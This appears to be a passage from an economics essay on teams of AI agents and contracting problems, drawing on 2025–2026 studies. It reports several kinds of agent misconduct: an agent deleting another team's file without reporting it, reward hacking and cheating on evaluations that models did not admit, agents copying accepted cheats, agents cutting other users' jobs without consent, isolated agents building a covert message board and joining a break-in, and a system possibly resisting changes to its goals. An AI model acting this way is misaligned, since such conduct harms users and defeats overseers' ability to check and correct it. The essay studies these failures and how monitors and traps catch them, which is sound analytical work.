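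If Ord's range for λ, 0.48 to 0.68, held for a team this large, which is a big assumption, the 10,000 agents did as much useful work as one agent would in ten months to a little over five years. About 95 percent or more of their tokens would then have been overhead. That overhead may be worth accepting to get an answer to a famous open problem within four days.

The messages may have contributed only a little to the result. Imas and colleagues cite an interview with Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than 10 percent of recent AI breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to what a single agent can do over a long period. They add that agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing up the work.

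Teams of agents may have more trouble when many parts have to fit together. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a team of agents that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

### What one agent knows and the others don't

Two sets of tests from 2025 found that teams of AI agents often failed. Mert Cemri and colleagues, cited by Imas and colleagues, found failure rates of 41 to 87 percent on various tasks. Agents worked at cross purposes, context got lost when they handed work to one another, and checks didn't work.

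They also cite Yubin Kim and colleagues, who compared single agents with several kinds of team. Teams performed 39 to 70 percent worse than single agents on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before. Teams without coordination amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times. In the furniture catalogue, if one worker recorded a bench's weight as 4 kilograms instead of 40, another would set the delivery charge too low, and a third might describe the bench as easy to carry.

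The same research found that the best arrangement depends predictably on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports a method that picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the cases held back to test it. A company could therefore avoid many of these losses by using a team only for tasks that suit one.

Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the failure rates are probably out of date. Losses were still large in experiments with 2026 models, but those experiments used different tasks, so they can't be used to update the exact figures.

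Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic asked four agents to make a joint decision. All four had evidence that favored the wrong option, but only one or a few had the facts that favored the right one, as if all four of the furniture company's agents knew that a timber supplier was cheap but only one knew that it was about to close. After discussion, teams from most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time.

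Teams using one model, Mythos 5, were right about 85 percent of the time. Azhar and Warren don't know why, but the result suggests that much of the loss in the other teams was avoidable, since the Mythos 5 teams had their information split in the same way.

Agents can also do badly because they all have the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services that could together handle eight of their requests. When the agents shared a record of past successes, they tended to make the same choices and left capacity unused. Groups did better when each agent also received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. With two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often in both cases, so the gain came from choosing differently from one another.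 Generating random numbers takes almost no computation, so that part of the loss was avoidable.

### Problems that nobody owns

An agent may also notice a problem and leave it for someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

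The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost $1,445 a patient on average.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 with two weaker models. In another task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team.

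Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the whole program, discover missed cases or try to fix the problem. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams after the researchers adjusted for differences between models. When they also adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the advantage fell to 4 points. This is good evidence but not proof, since runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

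The programmers kept to the part of the job the manager had given them, which is usually what a user wants from an agent, so they weren't shirking in Alchian and Demsetz's sense. Letting the agents discuss the work in a group chat or review one another's code didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety goals and make one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and able to change anyone's code. The checks still use tokens, but the team doesn't need an extra agent or a better model.

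### One agent each, or one for everybody

Agents that serve different people face an additional problem, because their users may want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this problem by comparing a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team of agents that each served one user and could message one another. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

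In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents took part. With one version of GPT-5.6, 82 percent of agents took any action in teams of four, compared with 25 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents using the GPT and Qwen models also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

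The table shows results for Opus 5 in three settings. For the clinic, the figure is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the patient they displaced was rebooked. For the other two settings, it is the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | Team after a change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users | A lead agent ranked jobs by value |
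| Time to add code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% | Agents knew the priorities, and a lead dropped the last job |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% | Stricter instructions about booking |

The coordinators apparently worked without the extra help, so the last two columns don't prove that a team is better than a coordinator with the same instructions. But the changes removed most of the teams' disadvantage.

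More communication didn't always help. In comparable clinic runs, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0 percent of the time without direct messages and 69.5 percent with them. Teams without direct messages could still share information through patient notes and the calendar.

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request. In at least 94 percent of cases, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in its context before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed Opus 5 cases with a software check that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. The agents honoured the request in 73 percent of the reruns, compared with 46 percent without the check. When only a lead agent could place the order, the figure was 47 percent, so having a lead, which had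 helped with the computing budget, barely helped here.

### Prices that nobody changes

If agents could learn from prices what is scarce, as Hayek argued people do, they would need fewer messages, but somebody has to change the prices. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated town based on a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked and bought food, and some owned businesses.

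When twelve times as many tourists arrived, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about three times as much. Total wages were only 3 percent higher, which could be due to chance. Agents changed the prices of only about 0.3 percent of menu items. Most of the gain therefore stayed with the businesses. In a separate test, 20 agents received 5,000 rupees each and still had about 97 percent of it after 311 simulated hours.

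The agents could trade competently, since about 96 percent of their economic actions succeeded. But they rarely used their power to set prices, doing so about 18 times in the roughly 28,000 actions of a typical run. The result may not apply to the best models, because Regmi and colleagues used small ones that anyone can download, and replacing one model with another changed every outcome they measured. They also acknowledge that the town's design made prices sticky, and they didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would help.

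Struski, Swistak and colleagues used AI agents in place of people to repeat classic experiments in which buyers and sellers both name prices (*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, 2026). Prices moved more slowly than in human markets toward the level that balances supply and demand, or never reached it, so the agents missed more of the possible gains from trade.

Markets designed for agents may work better. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a market that learned to send news requests to suitable agents. By the end, it succeeded 73 percent of the time, and both the agents and the platform made a profit. These results don't show whether an orchestrator could have assigned the same work more cheaply.

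### The work of staying organized

Sunehag uses the word "grasp" for how well a system performs with a given amount of work, and "grind" for success that takes a lot of work. A team may outperform each of its members and still need more work than a single system with their combined resources. Part of the extra work is setting up and running the organization, which can be difficult even if the task is simple. In the catalogue team, for example, somebody has to keep the shared files up to date and decide which version counts when two workers disagree.

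Sunehag thinks a project can avoid some of these costs by having an agent under human direction keep the records and assign the work. Agents that organize themselves may also develop goals that no user gave them, including keeping the group going. Imas and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared storage area during a security test and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the test would be graded. Because they could communicate so easily, about 700 of them were able to take part in breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

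### What better engineering could remove

Several of these losses seem to come from immature engineering. Unread messages, unassigned responsibility and identical choices all did less harm when researchers kept the same models but changed their instructions or the software around them. But a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another, so a company has to find out which remedy it needs. That search is also a cost, although the company can spread it over many similar jobs.

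Other overheads seem more likely to be unavoidable. When different people start out with different facts, somebody has to pass on the relevant ones, and an agent that needs them has to wait. Combining results also takes time, as the proofs about delay showed, even if every agent is reliable. But these unavoidable overheads may be very small, because an agent can read a message quickly and with few tokens.

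Ord's λ combines both kinds of cost. Extra agents may add little because some steps can't start until others finish, or because two agents do the same work. Training might reduce the duplication, but it can't change the order the task requires. If training raised λ from 0.5 to 0.8, sixteen agents would use about 1.7 times as many tokens as one agent, instead of four times as many.

A company can avoid the overhead of coordination by using one agent if that agent can hold all the necessary information and finish in time. Otherwise it needs several. Separate agents may also be necessary when users don't want to share private information with a common coordinator. A clinic can still set rules for every agent that books an appointment. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that a coordinator isn't always available when agents meet without anyone having planned it, such as when strangers' agents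 compete for the same resource.

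## Which contracting problems remain when the work is done by an AI agent?

Suppose the furniture company rents an AI agent from a supplier to look after its web shop. In Williamson's framework, the company needs protection when limited foresight, opportunism and specific investments occur together. If any of the three were missing when an AI agent does the work, much of the need for governance would disappear.

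### Instructions with gaps

An AI agent can read the company's delivery policy in seconds, but it can only take into account a limited amount of text at once. In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag (2026) lists this limit, called the context window, among the reasons why AI speeds up individual programmers more than it improves whole systems. The company's limited foresight is probably a more lasting problem, because however well an agent reasons, its instructions can't specify what to do in a case that nobody thought of.

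Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat AI alignment as a contracting problem. Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does in each situation. This is like an employment contract that sets the pay for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write such a contract, and they argue that nobody can write such a reward function either. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling a few targets without finishing the race.

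An AI agent's objective has gaps for much the same reasons a contract does. Developers can't imagine every situation, and covering the ones they do imagine takes work. They may not know how to turn some aims into a score, just as a court can't enforce a clause about something nobody can verify. They may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Rewarding whatever is easy to measure can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's result that teachers may neglect creative problem-solving if their pay depends on test scores, so a fixed salary can be better than a bonus. Similarly, if the furniture company can count the complaints an agent closes but can't tell whether the customers were satisfied, it may do better not to reward closing them.

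Most people who use AI agents today write their instructions in ordinary language and never see a reward function. That leaves two incomplete contracts, one in the developer's training and one in the user's instructions. Farrag recommends making the user's instructions more complete, with written specifications and tests that govern what the agent may produce. This matters more for AI than for conventional software tools because the same prompt can produce programs that behave differently each time. A gap in the instructions that did no harm in one version may cause trouble in the next. Farrag also argues that reliability is now limited by careful specification rather than the models' ability, but the supporting pilot study covered only three teams over four months. Specifications also take time to write.

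### Why a person walks around the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because nothing in the reward function covers vases. A human worker would walk around the vase, even if the contract covered only boxes.

The worker avoids breaking the vase because a human contract includes more than its written terms. A court might make the worker pay for the vase, other employers might hear about it, and the worker would probably feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they sign, so the employer doesn't need to mention vases in the contract, and the worker can trust that nobody will expect the boxes to be moved if the door is locked.

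A rule against breaking things would not be enough for the robot. If the boxes hold medical supplies for badly injured patients, nobody will care about a broken vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what the people around them would condemn, instead of learning a fixed list of values.

Current models have learned a lot about such norms from human writing, so this part of the problem is smaller than it was in 2018. But they don't always follow them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

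Penalties are harder to reproduce for an AI agent, which has no savings for a court to take and no career to lose. Developers can try to build in something like guilt by making the system rate actions lower if people would judge them wrong. Otherwise a person or a company has to bear the penalty, which gives them a reason to supervise the agent.

### Does opportunism need intent?

Williamson's definition of opportunism includes guile, which suggests an intention to deceive. But a company that pays for a working web shop and gets one that only passes the tests loses the same amount whatever the agent intended. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show how this can happen without any wish to cheat. In principle, an AI system has only the aims its developer gives it, but if the stated reward differs from what people want, the system can get a higher reward while producing a result they like less.

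In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute similarly counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Every model it tested for this on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but for a customer, asking the agent is still a poor substitute for checking its work.

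AI agents also cause trouble by doing too much, nearly the opposite of the shirking that worried Alchian and Demsetz. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43 percent of them as overeagerness and 6 percent as reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks without achieving its purpose. Nobody verified the complaints, and they may underrepresent reward hacking because users are less likely to notice it than a deleted folder.

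*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while Faisal reports 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant, so the individual figures are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 percent, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But sampling error can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

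Suppose these rates applied to the furniture company's work, and that checking a job costs $5 and always catches a cheat in time to prevent any loss. If an undetected cheat costs $200, the average loss on an unchecked job is $1.60 with the best model and about $126 with the worst, so the company should check only the worst model's jobs. But if a cheat costs $2,000, the best model's average loss rises to $16, and checking all of its jobs is worthwhile too. Better behaviour therefore reduces monitoring but doesn't eliminate it, and somebody still has to test the models to find out which ones behave well.

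How often an agent cheats also depends on the task, so a company can't infer its own rate from a public ranking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from an institute that campaigns on the dangers of AI, cites a finding by the testing organization METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one benchmark.

### Can developers design agents that don't cheat?

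Hadfield and Koh suggested that developers could build agents without the human reluctance to work. The evidence gives this some support. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. If one developer can get the cheating rate below 1 percent on a test where another's model cheats more than 60 percent of the time, much of the cost of cheating is avoidable. But AISI notes that developers have known about the problem for more than a year, so removing it altogether may be hard.

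The usual way to align an AI system is to have people or other models judge its outputs and correct it. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares this to a city that keeps order only by posting a policeman at every transaction. Chai would instead divide the system into modules that compete for computing resources, under rules that make good behaviour each module's best option. This idea draws on Coase and Alchian, who thought property rights could replace much supervision.

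The proposal mostly shifts the problem to measuring performance. Each module's performance has to be measured before it can receive its share of resources, and a module would have an incentive to cheat if that raised its measured performance. Chai concedes that no institution eliminates self-interest, and aims only to make bad behaviour costly, detectable and correctable. People would still have to design the modules, set the rules and monitor the results.

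Catching one agent's cheating may not deter other agents either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent did. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to new problems.

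In a human workshop, news that somebody was caught cheating usually warns others against it, but it seems to have also given these agents the idea. Removing rejected work that involved cheating from the shared record is an obvious precaution, but agents would then also lose any honest lessons that work contained.

### When doing gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model around two costs. The cost of having AI do a task is

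c_A = H/[K(A + P)]

where H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's private knowledge. The cost of having a person check the result is

c_H = wt/S

where w is the checker's pay, t is the time before the truth comes out, and S is the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years.

Doubling the computing power halves the first cost but doesn't change the second. Hiring better checkers may not help. If an expert has twice a beginner's experience but earns three times as much, each of the expert's checks costs 50 percent more.

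A firm will use AI for a task if that costs less than paying a person. The firm can safely rely on the result only if it is also willing to pay what checking costs. The figures in the table are invented.

| Task | Person does it | Agent does it | Checking the result | Most the firm would pay to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a product description | $20 | $1 | $2 | $10 |
| Forecast timber prices for five years | $2,000 | $50 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
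| Find out why a press keeps jamming | $200 | $1,000 | $10 | $50 |
| Choose the next head of the workshop | $500 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

At these costs, the company would give the agent the first two tasks, but it could afford to check only the product description. If the agent's costs fall by 90 percent, the agent becomes the cheaper choice for all four tasks. Having it find the fault in the press is then a clear gain, because anyone can see whether the press runs. The company would also be tempted to let the agent choose the head of the workshop, but it would have no affordable way to tell whether the agent had chosen well.

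Catalini and colleagues measure the danger as the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. In the example, this gap rises from zero to one-half. But the forecast was already unchecked when the gap was zero, because the jammed press, which people could check but AI couldn't fix cheaply, offset the forecast in the subtraction. A clearer measure would be the share of tasks that AI does and nobody can afford to check, which rises from one in four to two in four.

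Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen for two further reasons. People learn to check work by first doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer future experts. And when today's experts correct an AI system, their corrections become training data that helps replace them. The first effect is plausible but not yet well established. Babina and colleagues found that the junior share of the workforce rose at firms that hired staff to work on AI, although their data end before generative AI.

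### Who checks the checker?

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check an AI agent's work can create false confidence, because the two systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 orders wrong, and the manager expects the checker to miss one error in ten, leaving ten. If the checker is a copy of the agent and misreads the same delivery rule, it might miss half the errors and leave 50, while the manager still believes only ten remain.

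We can't tell from the model how much automated checking would help, because once a machine can do a check, such as running a standard test on a program, Catalini and colleagues count it as part of the work rather than as verification. Verification then includes only the checks that still need a person, so its high cost is partly a result of the definition. A company cares about the total cost of checking, which may fall even if the remaining checks are expensive.

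Automated checking creates the new job of checking the checker, but that job is often smaller. A person could review 200 of the orders the checker had approved and estimate how many errors it misses. If the company handled 10,000 orders instead of 1,000, a sample of 200 would be nearly as informative, so the cost of this review per order would fall. AISI does roughly this. It uses an AI monitor to look for cheating, tests the monitor against cases that people have found, and has people review transcripts before it publishes results. It still treats the monitor's count as a minimum, and the review slows its work.

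Another method is to set traps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. Designing the traps takes skill, but the same traps can test many models. They can't show how often an agent cheats in ways the designer didn't foresee.

Samples and traps work best for mistakes that are common and quickly visible. They are less useful for a rare disaster, which a sample of 200 will probably miss, and they don't help with the timber forecast. Nobody will know the right answer for five years, so until then a second AI system can only offer another opinion.

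### Locked in to a supplier

Specific investment doesn't depend on human psychology, so replacing people with AI doesn't remove it. AI does help in one respect, because a company can in principle copy an agent's notes, whereas the only programmer who understands the web shop's code can take that knowledge to another job. But if the notes are stored on the supplier's computers in a form that only its agent can use, the supplier controls them.

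Suppose the furniture company spends $40,000 on connecting the agent to its stock and order systems, refining its instructions and building a record of past cases. If it changed suppliers, it would have to spend $30,000 of that again. With two years of use ahead, the supplier could charge up to $1,250 a month more than an equally good rival before the company would gain by leaving. If the company had kept its instructions and records in its own files and used standard connections, it might have to spend only $6,000 again, and the supplier could add at most $250 a month. Some cost would remain because the company would have to test how the new model behaved with the old instructions. AI agents may also make switching cheaper by rebuilding the connections themselves.

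Sellers face the same hazard. *Redrawing the AI Map* considers general-purpose agents that choose among many suppliers' tools on a customer's behalf. If a supplier adapts its product to the way one such agent ranks and selects tools, the agent's owner can then hold up the supplier. An open technical standard doesn't prevent this if customers find the supplier only through that agent.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the more speculative possibility of hold-up by the AI system itself. If people later found a better reward function, a powerful system might resist the change, or people might have to "buy out" its old goal as they would an old contract. Ordinary business software doesn't pose this problem today because a customer can stop using it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think developers should plan for the problem when they set a system's first goal.

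### Who answers for the work?

A company can hand a task to somebody else's agent and remain responsible for the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* distinguishes the interface boundary, where users start tasks and software directs them, from the accountability boundary, where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result, signs it and defends it later. AI agents make it easy to move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary.

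Whether a company can move work to an outside agent depends on how much it costs to check the work and whether responsibility can pass to someone else. Reading figures from invoices is easy to check, and a supplier can agree to pay for mistakes, so the company can buy it as a separate service. An audit is different because its value depends on an auditor who will take responsibility for it. Some work can be split, as when an outside agent might draft a contract while the company's lawyer keeps control of the version the company signs. The theory fits these cases well, but they are illustrations and not a test of it.

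The theory also qualifies the prediction that firms will shrink as market transaction costs fall. A company might buy nearly all the work behind its annual accounts and still need people who understand the accounts well enough to sign them.

Moving work to agents can also scatter a company's rules across agents' instructions. Suppose an employee tells an agent to approve refunds of up to $200, and the company later lowers the limit to $100. If nobody updates the agent's instructions, it will keep approving refunds the company no longer allows. *Redrawing the AI Map* calls the work of finding, testing and updating such rules "rule debt", because it builds up unseen and the company has to do it eventually. A named owner for each rule would probably help, as it would with the agent teams that left problems for one another.

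Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to sell guarantees of what AI agents do. In the earlier example, where a cheat costs $2,000, a supplier that guaranteed the best model's work without checking it would need to charge at least $16 a job. If it could check each job for $5, it could charge much less, so the guarantee gives it a reason to check. But the supplier would face Arrow's insurance problem. When an order goes wrong, the supplier may blame vague instructions and the company may blame the agent. Without a record of what the company asked for and what the agent did, an outsider would struggle to tell who was right.
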